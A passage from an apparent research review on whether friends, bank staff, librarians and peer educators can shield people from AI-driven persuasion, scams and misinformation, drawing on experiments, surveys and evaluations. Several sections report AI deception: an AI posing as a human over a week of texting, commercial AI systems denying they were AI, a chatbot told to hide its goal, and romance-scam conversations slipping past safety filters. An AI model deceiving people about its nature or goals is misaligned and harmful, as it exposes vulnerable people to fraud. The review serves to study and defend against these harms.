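Viewers rated the men in plain shirts 0.54 standard deviations lower on their qualifications and trustworthiness as sources of medical advice. Yet the viewers who watched these men remembered more of the facts, and their willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine was 8.8 percentage points higher. Several weeks later, they were 15 percentage points more likely to report that they or someone in their household had since gotten a flu shot. Many participants had dropped out by then, so the flu shot figure is less certain.

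The speaker in a plain shirt had the greatest advantage among men who had never had a flu vaccine. Men who had been vaccinated in the past two years responded more to other changes, such as a doctor of their own race or a White doctor who acknowledged past breaches of trust by the medical profession. These results are a reason not to choose intermediaries by their rank in trust surveys, since people may rate a doctor above a neighbour and still be more willing to act on what the neighbour tells them.

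Peers can also correct false claims without much expertise. Badrinathan and Chauchard studied this in India, where many people use encrypted messaging apps that outside fact-checkers can't monitor, so corrections have to come from other members of a chat. In an online experiment with about 5,100 people, a correction from another user substantially reduced belief in false stories. Adding a source seldom helped much. This is encouraging for ordinary group members, but people may accept a confident and mistaken correction just as easily. The corrections did not come from participants' own friends, so the experiment tested the format of peer correction more than the effect of a relationship.

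### Changing only who people think is speaking

The cleanest tests of whether a speaker's identity matters use the same AI throughout and vary what people believe about it. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people each discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held in a short conversation with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief. The researchers told some participants that the chatbot was an AI and others that it was an "expert".

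Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two descriptions. Among people told they were talking to an expert, 45% clearly referred to a human in later comments, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Boissin and colleagues conclude that a human expert with the same facts should do equally well, but doubt that most people could gather so many facts during a conversation.

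Labels on written messages also make little difference. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as paying college athletes, and attributed it to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. The label had no significant effect, although 92% of those who saw one believed it, but older people reacted about 3 points more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. The researchers chose little-discussed policies, so people may have had few reasons to resist either source.

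The speaker's identity mattered more in a study of a more personal subject. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited 554 people in the US and Britain with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine. Each named a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed, and those in the two main groups debated it with a chatbot. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points out of 100 among those who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker.

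The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected an AI to seem more neutral and less threatening. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral, which statistically accounted for much of the difference. Ballot and colleagues suggest people may have grown warier of chatbots since the earlier experiments, and may pay more attention to the source when their own health is at stake. But they excluded 87 people who doubted their partner was human, so those who remained in the group told they were talking to a human may have been unusually trusting.

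When people do care who is speaking, labeling a message as human-written can make them less critical. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants rated the logic of online comments, some of which contained fallacies. Among the 415 who correctly identified the label they had seen, fallacious comments received higher average ratings under a human label (3.35) than under an AI label (2.48) or no label (2.35).

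*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who talked to a live human adviser were about equally likely to think it was a human or an AI, and their guess made no difference to whether they changed their answer. This is weaker evidence than randomly telling people their adviser was a human or an AI, because participants formed these beliefs themselves. Human advisers persuaded people most often when arguing for the truth and least often when arguing for something they knew to be false. An honest friend may therefore have some advantage over a dishonest one, even in text.

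In the same experiment, a helpful track record made the AI more persuasive, but not the human persuaders. The humans were strangers, so their record covered only the session, which is a poor substitute for the librarian's twenty years. Still, the result suggests that an AI can acquire at least part of what makes a trusted adviser influential.

Averages may also hide people who reject a chatbot because of what they think it is. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts from an earlier debunking experiment in which some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." That person might listen more to a friend who shares some of their distrust of official sources, although nobody tested this with the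 same participants.

### Explaining what the persuader wants

Labelling a chatbot as AI does little to protect people who already know they are talking to one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The conversation moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. Nearly everyone in both groups recognised that they were talking to a chatbot.

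A third group saw the same label and a summary of the chatbot's purpose. The summary quoted the position the chatbot would argue for, its method, and its instruction to hide its goal. The shift in opinion fell to 6.3 points. These participants argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they didn't become noticeably angrier or leave sooner.

A trusted intermediary could offer a similar explanation. A son might tell his father that the company behind a shopping site's friendly assistant earns money when he buys something. That would probably be more useful than telling him the assistant is a computer. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed the warning on an on-screen card rather than having a relative give it, and the card quoted the chatbot's real instructions, which the son would usually have to guess. Even with this unusually complete warning, half of the chatbot's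 effect remained.

Warnings can also make people less receptive to accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, asked ChatGPT to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans and instructed it to remain truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that the chatbot's training data favoured the opposing political party. The strongest version of this warning reduced the correction's effect by 28%. Among people who had firmly believed the misconception, the share who completely abandoned it fell from 34% to 22%.

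Participants who saw that version wrote and argued more, but the warning didn't make them more accurate. A friend who calls every chatbot biased could have the same effect. To improve someone's discernment, the friend has to help them find out which claims are true, as well as who might want them to believe the false ones.

### Reminding a friend and defending one

The messenger seems to matter most for whether people pay attention, vote, or are willing to take a step such as getting vaccinated. Content seems to matter more for opinions about unfamiliar policies and for many false beliefs, though health is a likely exception. One plausible reason is that a reminder to vote contains almost no new information except that someone the recipient knows cares whether they vote. In a long debate about a policy, most of the arguments are new, and people can respond to them without caring much who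 makes them.

Reminding a friend to vote is also much easier than defending a friend against a persuader. Most people in the Outvote study voted even without a message, and nobody was trying to talk them out of it. Stopping a friend from sending money to a scammer means contradicting what the friend now believes, perhaps while the scammer is still sending messages. Earlier experiments found that AI persuades largely by supplying many claims, and a friend won't necessarily know the facts needed to answer them.

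A friend may still be the best person to get someone to consider those facts. The librarian can persuade the retired woman to stop and listen, and the bank can then tell her whether her account is in danger. This approach would rely on a personal relationship to get her attention, where relationships seem to help, and on a reliable source for the facts. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which tested the combination.

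None of these experiments tested someone the participant knew against a persuasive AI either. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much persuasion by text happens between friends, or between doctors and their patients, and that such relationships can make messages unusually effective. A direct test could recruit pairs of friends, have an AI persuade one member of each pair of a false claim, and then randomly assign that person to discuss it with their friend, with a stranger who had the same information, or with nobody. Comparing the friend with the stranger would isolate the effect of the relationship. The test should also include some true claims, to show whether friends help each other tell true claims from false ones or just talk each other out of whatever the AI told them.

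## Can a third person stop a scam in progress?

A third person can sometimes stop a scam in progress by keeping the victim from paying, even without winning an argument with the scammer. The evidence comes mostly from surveys, individual cases and comparisons between groups that may have differed from the start. DeLiema and Kolluri (2025) acknowledge in *New Interventions for Older Adult Victim-Survivors of Financial Fraud* that there is very little research on what protects older adults from fraud. Most of the research concerns scams run by humans, so applying it to AI is an inference.

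### The stages of a scam

A typical scam moves through contact, trust, urgency, secrecy and payment, though not always in that order. AARP, a US organisation for people over 50, describes a case from Columbus, Ohio, that had all five. A caller posing as a county sheriff told a woman in her sixties that there was a warrant for her arrest because she had missed jury duty. A fake police captain and a fake judge joined the call, which made the story more believable. They told her she could avoid arrest only by depositing $15,000 at a cryptocurrency kiosk in a local store. She went to her bank and said she needed the cash to buy her husband a boat.

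An outsider could have stopped this scam at any stage. A relative who overheard the first call could have told the target to hang up, and a friend could have looked up the sheriff's real number. Anyone who persuaded her to wait until the next morning would have removed the urgency. The scam got as far as the bank counter, where she refused a cashier's check or a wire transfer and insisted on cash.

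The branch manager, India Pitts, took her into a private office and asked about the boat. The woman couldn't give any details, and after 20 minutes she began to tell the real story. Pitts put her in touch with the bank's fraud department and the local police, then asked her to fetch her phone from her car. The scammer had been on hold for 40 minutes. Pitts thinks this was when the woman realised something was wrong, but she was fully convinced only after officers at the police station confirmed there was no warrant. Pitts had slowed her down and brought in people who knew the facts, and the librarian could do the same for the retired woman.

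Other scams build trust for weeks before asking for money. In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal poses as a friend or lover and steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people from inside the compounds in Southeast Asia that run these scams, including many survivors of trafficking. Workers start with "wrong number" texts or dating profiles, learn about the target's job, family and savings, and move promising targets to an encrypted app. They then message the victim regularly for weeks or months. Once the victim trusts them, senior staff take over and introduce the investment, which shows small early profits that the victim can often withdraw. They press for large, urgent payments only after that.

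This slower pace gives friends more time to notice the scam, but for most of that time they may see only that the victim has a new online friend. A friend who calls the investment a scam may lose credibility when the victim withdraws some money. The best time to intervene is probably when the online friend first mentions investing, before the small profits appear.

### What AI changes

AI mainly reduces the work needed to build trust. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and gaining their trust, mostly by following scripts. These conversations take so much labour that workers drop targets who seem poor or unresponsive. If AI held the conversations, scammers would have less reason to drop anyone and could target people who were not previously worth weeks of effort. Gressel and colleagues also found that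 scam organisations already use language models widely.

The researchers also tested whether an AI could do this work. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged messages with what they thought were two people, one of whom was an AI set up to text like a human. Participants trusted the AI more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human operator's. This is direct evidence that AI can build trust over a week, much longer than the 14-minute conversations in the persuasion experiments. But the sample was small, and doing what a study partner asks is very different from sending a scammer your savings. The experiment also didn't test whether a friend's warning would have helped.

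When researchers tested popular safety filters on romance-baiting conversations, the filters detected none of them, probably because friendly messages look harmless out of context. Commercial AI systems also denied being AI when asked. A sister who knows that the victim has never met the generous new boyfriend in person may therefore notice a scam that a filter can't detect.

So far, people rarely report that a scam involved AI. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that 22,364 of the complaints the FBI received in 2025 involved AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. The FBI thinks the true figure may be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims often can't tell who or what wrote to them. People aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to internet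 crime of all kinds, about 60% more than in 2024, according to AARP.

However a scammer gains a victim's trust, the victim still has to send the money. AI has so far changed this stage the least, and researchers have studied the role of outsiders most at this stage.

### Does it help to have someone to ask?

In *Exposed to Scams*, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,408 people in the US and Canada who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a network of consumer organisations. Of these, 47% had not engaged with the scammer, 30% had engaged but lost nothing, and 23% had lost money. Among those who engaged, 20% said that an organisation had intervened or tried to, through staff such as bank tellers or wire transfer employees. Of the people who reported an intervention, 51% avoided losing money.

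Of everyone who engaged, 30 out of every 53, or about 57%, lost nothing. This implies that about 58% of the people without an intervention lost nothing, slightly more than the 51% with one.

This doesn't mean that tellers make things worse, because they usually step in when someone is about to pay, by which time many of the more suspicious targets have already dropped out. If everyone who reported an intervention would otherwise have paid, the interventions saved about half of them, but if half would have changed their minds anyway, the interventions may have saved nobody. The survey data can't show which is true because they include no comparable group of people who were about to pay and met no teller.

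Respondents who had engaged with a scam were also more likely to lose money if they had nobody to discuss the offer with, or chose not to discuss it. This too is a correlation. People who already have doubts may be more likely to ask a friend, and the doubts themselves could protect them. The type of scam could also explain some of the difference. People may be less likely to ask a friend about an ordinary purchase, and 47% of those who reported an online purchase scam lost money, compared with 3% for fake tax collection. Victims also reported more loneliness, but they answered after the scam, which could have made them lonelier.

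The respondents were also self-selected. The researchers invited more than 90,000 people who had reported scams, and fewer than 2% gave usable answers. All of them had recognised the scam and reported it, so the survey left out anyone who still believed the scammer.

Friends may help in advance by passing on news of scams. More than 40% of respondents had learned about fraud by word of mouth, and only 9% of those who had already heard of the particular scam lost money, compared with 34% of those who had not. Respondents also suggested looking for misspelled words, but this advice is less useful now that AI can write error-free phishing messages, which impersonate a trusted organisation to obtain money or passwords.

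A later FINRA Foundation brief casts more doubt on the idea that company alone protects people. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Do older adults’ “routine activities” increase fraud risk?*, surveyed 905 people, with an average age of 75, whom postal inspectors had identified as responding to fraudulent mail. The researchers counted how many of five types of fraud each person had lost money to in the past year. They expected more fraud among people who lived alone, had little social contact or rarely asked others about financial decisions, but the count was related to loneliness and not to any of these three factors.

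The researchers suggest that the quality of relationships may matter more than how often people see each other. They didn't measure quality, but they cite earlier work linking negative exchanges with close contacts to financial exploitation, whatever the size of a person's network. This would fit the loneliness result, since someone can have lunch with others every day and still have nobody they would tell about an embarrassing investment.

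However, the study included only people who had already responded to at least one fraudulent mailing. Anyone whose neighbour had stopped them from ever responding would not be in the sample. The results therefore show that ordinary social contact doesn't predict how many kinds of fraud a known victim suffers, but such contact could still keep some people from becoming victims at all.

### The BankSafe evaluation

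AARP's BankSafe is an online course that teaches bank and credit union staff to spot financial exploitation and intervene before the money leaves the account. It takes about an hour and uses videos and games based on real cases. Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology and AARP evaluated it in a six-month pilot with 1,816 employees at nearly 500 branches of 82 institutions in 11 states.

AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* reports that trained employees each saved customers an average of $865, compared with $70 for other employees. Trained employees also reported more than four times as many suspected incidents.

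| | Trained | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Employees (calculated) | about 1,040 | about 780 |
| Total kept in customers' accounts | $900,915 | $54,384 |
| Average per employee | $865 | $70 |
| Average without one $500,000 case | about $385 | $70 |

The last row matters because a few large cases can dominate an average like this. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* reports that one customer in the pilot avoided losing $500,000. If the trained group's total includes that customer, that one case makes up more than half of it. Without it, trained employees would have saved about five and a half times as much as the others, instead of twelve times. The typical case was much smaller, since the average victim had less than $20,000 in her account.

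AARP refers to a control group, but neither its accounts of the study nor the summary in Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report* mentions random assignment. AARP's *Bank Tellers Can Help Fight Financial Exploitation, Study Finds* describes the comparison group as employees who "didn't complete the training". If some of them could have completed it and chose not to, the trained group may have been more motivated from the start. AARP also recruited the institutions for the pilot, so they were not a random sample of banks.

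Trained employees may also have become better at recording what they did. An untrained teller who talks a customer out of a withdrawal might not think to report it, while a trained one would probably report an attempted exploitation. Some of the difference in savings could therefore come from better reporting.

AARP had a stake in the results. It developed the course, ran the pilot and published the report with Virginia Tech, and its BankSafe director was a co-author. The published summaries don't identify a separate funder. AARP now estimates that BankSafe has saved $400 million, but this isn't independent confirmation because, as AARP explains, the figure relies partly on the average loss prevented in the same 2019 study.

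Despite these problems, BankSafe may well work. Even a difference of $315 per employee would be a good return on an hour of training, if the training caused it. But the results are less relevant to AI, because the suspected perpetrator was a family member in 70% of the cases that staff stopped, and most of the course deals with perpetrators whom the victim knows. Noticing a relative who hovers at the counter is quite different from noticing that a customer is being persuaded by an AI over the phone.

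A randomised trial has tested similar training, but on an easier task. In *Educating novice practitioners to detect elder financial abuse*, Harries, Davies and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 154 trainee health and social care workers to receive training or simply continue judging written cases. *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse*, a later analysis of the trial, reports that the training improved their decisions, measured against experts' ratings of the same cases. This shows that people can learn to recognise abuse in written cases. A better test of BankSafe would randomly assign whole branches and then track customers' actual losses.

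### Trusted contacts and payment holds

Bank and brokerage staff need some authority to act on their suspicions. A customer can name a trusted contact, such as a daughter or friend, whom the firm may call if something looks wrong. A payment hold delays a suspicious transaction while someone investigates. Since 2016, many US states have passed laws, based on a model act, that let financial professionals use these tools but don't require them to. Rice Business reports that 30 states had adopted some version of the act by 2020.

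States adopted these laws at different times, so researchers could compare places that had them with places that did not yet. Carlin, Umar and Yi (2023), in *Deputizing financial institutions to fight elder abuse*, found that financial professionals reported less elder abuse to the US Treasury after adoption. Recorded financial crimes against older people also fell in separate FBI data, which makes it less likely that staff had just changed their reporting habits. In an earlier draft, Carlin and colleagues estimated a modest drop of 0.3 cases a month per county by the second year (7% of a standard deviation) and 0.6 by the fourth (15%).

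This is probably the best evidence that outsiders can prevent financial abuse on a large scale. States that adopted the laws early might have been improving in other ways. The estimates also measure the combined effect of the laws' provisions, so they can't show whether calling a trusted contact works better than holding a payment. But Carlin and colleagues found a stronger effect where older people were more isolated. A plausible explanation is that financial staff matter most when no friend or relative is around to notice.

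Minnesota law lets financial institutions hold suspicious transactions for several weeks. DeLiema, Sommers and Binder (2023), in *Temporary Account Holds to Protect Vulnerable Adults at Risk of Financial Exploitation*, counted 286 cases referred to the state in 2022, a quarter of which led to holds. Strangers were responsible for more than two thirds of the cases, which makes these cases more like AI-run scams than the BankSafe cases are. By 2024, there were 638 investigations. Of these, 19% led to holds, which protected $8 million, according to DeLiema (2025), in *Financial Autonomy Versus Financial Safety*. That is roughly $66,000 per hold. Nobody knows how much of this money victims would have lost without the holds, or how much they sent to scammers later.

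Police can also start the process. Under Minnesota law, as published in Justia's *2020 Minnesota Statutes* (2020), brokers and investment advisers must delay a payment if police, prosecutors or the state's commerce commissioner give them reasonable grounds to suspect exploitation. The police and a bank can each have part of the evidence. For example, the police may know that an account belongs to a scammer, while the bank knows who is about to pay into it.

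In Operation Level Up, the FBI identifies people who are currently losing money to cryptocurrency investment scams and warns them directly. The programme has notified more than 8,000 people since 2024 and, according to HSToday, cut losses by more than $500 million, or about $62,500 per person. That estimate depends on a guess about how much more each victim would have paid. An FBI agent who calls unexpectedly about someone's savings also sounds a lot like the fake sheriff in Ohio. A local police officer or a friend could help by confirming that the warning is genuine.

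### Coached victims, false alarms and payments nobody sees

Many scammers tell their targets not to speak to anyone, and some coach them on how to answer a teller's or cashier's questions, as DeLiema and colleagues note in *Exposed to Scams*. *Stopping a Scam Before It Started* describes a scammer who told a customer of Patelco, a California credit union, that its staff could not be trusted. An employee kept asking questions anyway and stopped a $40,000 transfer. The questions that work seem to be ones the victim hasn't rehearsed, such as what kind of boat the money is for. However, banks and training providers tend to publicise their successes, so these cases don't show how often a good cover story fools staff.

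AI could make coaching more effective. If the woman in Ohio had kept her phone to her ear, the scammers could have made up a boat for her while she stood at the counter. An AI could do this for thousands of victims at once, while a human scammer can do it for only one. Staff therefore have a reason to speak to customers in private and off the phone, as Pitts did.

False alarms are unavoidable because most unusual payments are honest. Suppose that older customers make 1,000 large withdrawals at a group of branches in a year, and ten of those withdrawals are for scammers. If staff question 50 customers and catch eight of the ten scams, they have done very well, but 42 of the people they questioned were not being scammed. Suspicion is also common among bank staff. In *Safeguarding Older People from Financial Abuse* (Phelan, O'Donnell and McCarthy, 2019), about two thirds of 898 staff at five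 Irish banks said they had at some point suspected that a customer was being abused financially.

For most of those 42 customers, a friendly question takes a minute or two, but a hold of several weeks can do damage. Gao, DeLiema and Bindra (2025), in *Financial Protection vs Autonomy*, interviewed 12 older fraud victims or their representatives about holds on their accounts. More than half appreciated what the bank had tried to do. Others felt it had taken away their right to control their own money, and a minority couldn't pay for daily needs or saw their credit scores fall. DeLiema reports anger and mistrust towards the institutions, which is a serious problem for an intermediary that needs customers to confide in it next time.

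Rules that make holds easier to challenge give customers some protection. *Minnesota Statutes 2024* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2024) gives people the right to appeal when a broker or investment adviser holds their money, and requires the state to decide within five business days. The interviewees asked for clearer communication and emotional support. Staff could also hold only the suspicious payment and leave the rest of the account open for groceries and rent. These measures should make it less common for a competent adult to hear all the evidence and still want to pay, but they don't settle what to do when that happens.

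Unequal access is a less obvious problem. DeLiema, Sommers and Binder found that Minnesota received far fewer referrals involving Black, Hispanic, Asian, American Indian and immigrant adults than the size of these groups would suggest. A system that depends on staff noticing something unusual may be less effective for customers they don't know as well.

Many payments go through without another person seeing them. In 2025, Americans made more than 13,000 complaints about fraud involving cryptocurrency kiosks, with losses of $389 million, up from $246 million the year before, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026). The woman in Ohio had to withdraw cash before she could use a kiosk, which gave the bank a chance to intervene, but no teller sees a transfer made from a banking app at midnight. AARP's case for training tellers cites a survey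 in which more than 80% of adults over 50 still used branches, but that survey dates from 2016.

AARP has since adapted its course for shops that sell gift cards and companies that run payment apps. A trusted contact may also help with online payments, if the firm spots the problem and the customer has named somebody other than the person taking the money. Unlike tellers, friends can stop a scam however the victim plans to pay, but only if the victim tells them about it before the money is gone.

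## Can librarians and peer educators teach people to resist manipulation?

Teaching can protect someone even when no bank teller or friend knows that a scammer is calling. In a large trial in Indian village libraries, a four-session course made students better at telling true claims from false ones, and most of the gain remained four months later. But the teachers weren't librarians, and the lessons weren't about AI. Shorter lessons have had mixed results, although a few sentences of warning just before a conversation with a chatbot seem to weaken the chatbot's influence.

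### The Bihar library course

False and sometimes dangerous beliefs about health are common in Bihar, India's poorest state. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) found in *Countering Misinformation Early* that 55% of students in their comparison group thought exorcism could cure snake bites. They worked with Jeevika, a state agency that promotes rural livelihoods, to test whether a free certificate course could change such beliefs. Jeevika's staff invited families with children aged 13 to 18, and about 13,500 students from 583 villages signed up.

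The researchers then randomly chose about half of the villages for lessons on misinformation. Students in the other villages learned conversational English, so both groups spent the same amount of time in class with a teacher and classmates. Both courses met after school in 100 community libraries for four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks.

The misinformation course first covered what misinformation is and the harm it can do, then the biases that lead people to believe it. In the third session, students learned how to judge a source, trace where a picture came from and decide whether to share something. In part of the last session, one student played a parent who repeats a false health claim at dinner and another practised responding, which is difficult in a culture that discourages young people from contradicting their elders. Students also had homework, including discussions with their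 families, and took home a summary sheet after each session.

In the weeks after the course, interviewers visited the students and asked them to rate eight health claims, half of them true. Discernment was 0.32 SD higher in the villages that had the misinformation course. This is an intention-to-treat effect, and students attended three of the four sessions on average. The improvement remained when the researchers excluded the two claims that teachers had discussed in class. Among the false claims, the claim that cow urine cures COVID-19 lost the most support.

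The students also became slightly more doubtful of true claims. Amar and colleagues think this is a reasonable tradeoff where mainstream news can't always be trusted, and mention that Indian channels showed video game footage as real combat during the 2025 conflict with Pakistan. The tradeoff would be harder to justify in a town with reliable news. Four months later, though, the researchers could no longer detect the extra doubt.

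For that later test, they phoned 2,059 of the students. Those who had taken the misinformation course still scored 0.26 SD higher on discernment of health claims. They also scored 0.31 SD higher on political stories that had spread during India's 2024 election, although the course had deliberately avoided politics. If they had only memorised which health claims were false, they would have done no better on politics. The political result is probably the most encouraging in the trial, because AI can produce new false claims faster than any teacher can discuss them.

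The researchers also questioned one parent or guardian of each student they phoned. Parents of students in the misinformation course were 0.27 SD better at judging health claims than parents in the comparison group, even though they hadn't taken the course. Amar and colleagues suggest that the homework and summary sheets may have started conversations at home. If so, some students acted as intermediaries for their parents.

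### What the course didn't change

The course improved students' judgement more than their willingness to act on it. When the researchers offered students a lottery for a magazine or newspaper subscription, those who had taken the misinformation course were no more likely to choose a respected newspaper over an entertainment magazine. The researchers also invited students to become "truth ambassadors", who would help the local government counter rumours during a crisis. The course had no significant overall effect across these two measures.

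Boys became more willing to take part, but girls didn't. Amar and colleagues suggest that girls face more pressure not to confront people or take on public roles. Students overall said they were less likely to pass on a friend's false claim, but they remained reluctant to correct the friend. This is a problem if a class is meant to produce intermediaries, because a student who recognises a scam but says nothing can't protect anyone else. The parents' improvement suggests students may have found it easier to share a handout or talk about homework than to tell someone they were wrong.

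These measures recorded what students chose or said in a survey. The researchers wanted to check whether more of the students were later vaccinated, but couldn't get the records.

The trial also can't show how much a librarian's personal standing would help. The 50 teachers were school teachers, journalists, professors and fact-checkers. A media literacy organisation had selected them from 400 applicants and trained them for two days. They visited each class once every two or three weeks. A different organisation recruited the English teachers, so better teaching may explain part of the result.

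But local trust may have helped fill the classes. Jeevika's women workers, known locally as *didis*, reminded families about each session. More than 95% of parents in both groups said they would enrol their children again, and over a quarter of them mentioned their trust in Jeevika. The library may have mattered too. Girls attended more often than boys, possibly because they had few other safe places to go after school. A real librarian might therefore help most by getting people to come and keep coming, even if someone else teaches the class.

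### One visit or several sessions

An earlier attempt in the same state had failed. *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2020) reports a trial with 1,224 adults in the city of Gaya during India's 2019 election. Interviewers visited them at home, showed them how to trace a photograph and use a fact-checking website, corrected four false political stories, and left a leaflet with six tips. The comparison group heard about plastic pollution instead.

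Two weeks later, people who had received the training were no better on average at identifying false stories. Supporters of the ruling party had become worse at recognising false stories that favoured their side, while others had improved.

| | Home visit | Library course |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | Adults who used WhatsApp | Students aged 13–18, few with their own phone |
| Time | One visit of 45–60 minutes, including a survey | Four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks |
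| Setting | At home with an interviewer | In a class with a teacher |
| Subject | Party politics during an election | Health |
| Claims in the test | 12 false, 2 true | 4 false, 4 true |
| Average effect | None detected | 0.32 SD |

The extra time may explain the better result, but the two programmes differed in too many ways to be sure. The adults in Gaya also had less room to improve, since they correctly rejected about 10 of the 12 false stories, while large shares of the students in the library trial believed the false claims.

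Other evidence somewhat supports longer courses. Amar and colleagues found no effect among students who attended only one session, and most outcomes improved only among those who attended at least three. But keen students may have both attended more and learned more. The researchers also report that a four-minute video in Côte d'Ivoire improved discernment by 0.12 to 0.15 SD, and a list of tips in India by 0.11 SD, though only among urban internet users. They compare these with a six-month programme, which had effects closer to those in Bihar.

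The subject of a lesson may matter as much as the time spent on it. A lesson that begins by correcting stories about someone's own party gives that person a reason to defend the party. In the library course, students' results didn't depend on which party their household was likely to support, and what they learned about health helped them judge political stories later. A librarian who wants to prepare people for political deception might therefore do better to start with miracle cures or fake parcel messages. This is only a guess from two very different trials, but starting with these subjects would also help the librarian avoid seeming partisan.

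### Community trainers in Ukraine

A programme in Ukraine relied much more on personal relationships. IREX, a US non-profit that works on education and development, trained 361 people to run sessions on news and propaganda for people they already knew through work or their community. The trainers included librarians, teachers and police officers, according to New America's *A New Program Has Helped Bring Better Media Literacy to Ukraine* (2018). Each received a curriculum of nearly 200 pages, along with tea and cookies, and could choose which exercises to use. About 15,000 people took part, most of them for around half a day.

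In *Winning the war on state-sponsored propaganda*, Murrock, Amulya and colleagues (2018) compared 207 people who had attended the sessions about a year and a half earlier with 205 who had not. Everyone read one false news story and one accurate one and answered questions about them. On the false story, attendees got 63.8% of the answers right, compared with 56.5% in the other group. IREX's summary says attendees were 13% more likely to identify and analyse a fake story correctly, but the difference in scores was 7.3 percentage points.

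On the accurate story, both groups got only about a third of the answers right, with no significant difference between them. The programme may therefore have taught people to recognise signs of manipulation without making them better at recognising sound reporting. It didn't seem to make them cynical, though. Among people who followed the news, 55% of those who had attended trusted at least one source, compared with 50% of those who hadn't.

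A difference that lasts a year and a half after half a day of teaching would be impressive, especially compared with the failed home visits in Gaya. IREX thinks people learned more because they trusted the person teaching them. But Murrock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had compared this approach with any other way of delivering the course. The published scores also combine the results for all the trainers, so they don't show whether librarians did better than police officers.

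IREX also didn't assign people to the programme at random. The two groups were similar in age, sex and region, and the analysis adjusted for education, but people who accept an invitation to discuss propaganda may already be better at recognising it. Renee Hobbs, a media literacy researcher who wasn't involved, praised the study for testing people on real articles. But she also told New America that IREX had evaluated its own programme and hadn't asked about participants' politics, which can strongly affect what news they trust.

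Libraries can offer this kind of teaching widely. UNDP's *Digital Education Hubs* reports that more than 3,000 Ukrainian libraries now teach digital literacy. Its evidence that the teaching works is a survey in which users said their skills had grown, but those skills include much more than recognising deception. *Beyond Fake News*, a book chapter on Ukrainian programmes, warns that libraries can't take sole responsibility for teaching people to judge information.

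### Advice between peers

Many people who need this advice would never sign up for a class. *Training and Embedding Cybersecurity Guardians in Older Communities* (Nicholson, Morrison and colleagues, 2021) describes how a Northumbria University team tried to reach them through other older people in the north-east of England. The team recruited and supported 14 "CyberGuardians", mostly from a heritage centre and the University of the Third Age, a network of learning groups for retired people. The CyberGuardians learned about passwords, scams and protective software in workshops that included a live demonstration of password cracking. The trainers avoided technical language and compared encryption to juicing an orange.

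Over the next nine months, the CyberGuardians gave advice to about 470 people. Those people said they had passed it on to another 350, bringing the project's total to about 820. Nicholson reports in *Creating and Understanding CyberGuardians in Communities* that casual conversations were common and may be the best way to spread the advice. CyberGuardians often talked about how they had changed their own habits. They had trouble finding an audience for their online workshops during the pandemic, because people seldom look for security advice until something has gone wrong.

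After one of the CyberGuardians appeared on regional television, strangers stopped them in the street but didn't ask for help. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that people can recognise someone without trusting them with a problem.

The project's final report can't show that anyone became harder to deceive. The researchers saw signs of better habits around passwords and phishing but hadn't properly analysed the data. Most participants were fairly wealthy and had good social connections, so the people they told were probably not the most isolated. The figure of 350 also depends on what people remembered telling others.

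PEN America's pilot has the same weakness, and it is not even certain that its messengers became more confident. PEN America trained 501 messengers but received only 165 surveys at the start of workshops and 150 at the end, so the averages leave out most of the people it trained. Its estimate of 1,300 conversations is based on data for the first four months.

PEN America had the messengers encourage people to get news from a wider range of sources, because relying on a few like-minded ones can make false claims more convincing. But people who do this can still believe a caller who falsely claims to be from their bank.

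The individual stories are more informative than the averages. Jaqueline Gil, a messenger in Miami, talked to a colleague who got much of her information from social media. The colleague later began sending Gil quotes and asking whether she thought they were valid, which is how a trusted local intermediary is supposed to help. Corey Harris in Phoenix had less success. His relative didn't change his news habits much, though the two found a calmer way to disagree. PEN America now thinks messengers might do better to start with a particular issue they care about than with news habits in general.

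Confidence ratings can be misleading even when everyone answers. Before the Ukrainian sessions, 60% of participants said they checked news against other sources, and 82% said so afterwards. But when IREX asked some of them a year and a half later, only 32% recalled doing so before the training. Depending on which "before" figure is right, the programme raised checking by 22 percentage points or by 50. A messenger who feels ready to talk to a relative could likewise misjudge how the conversation will go.

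### What to teach about AI

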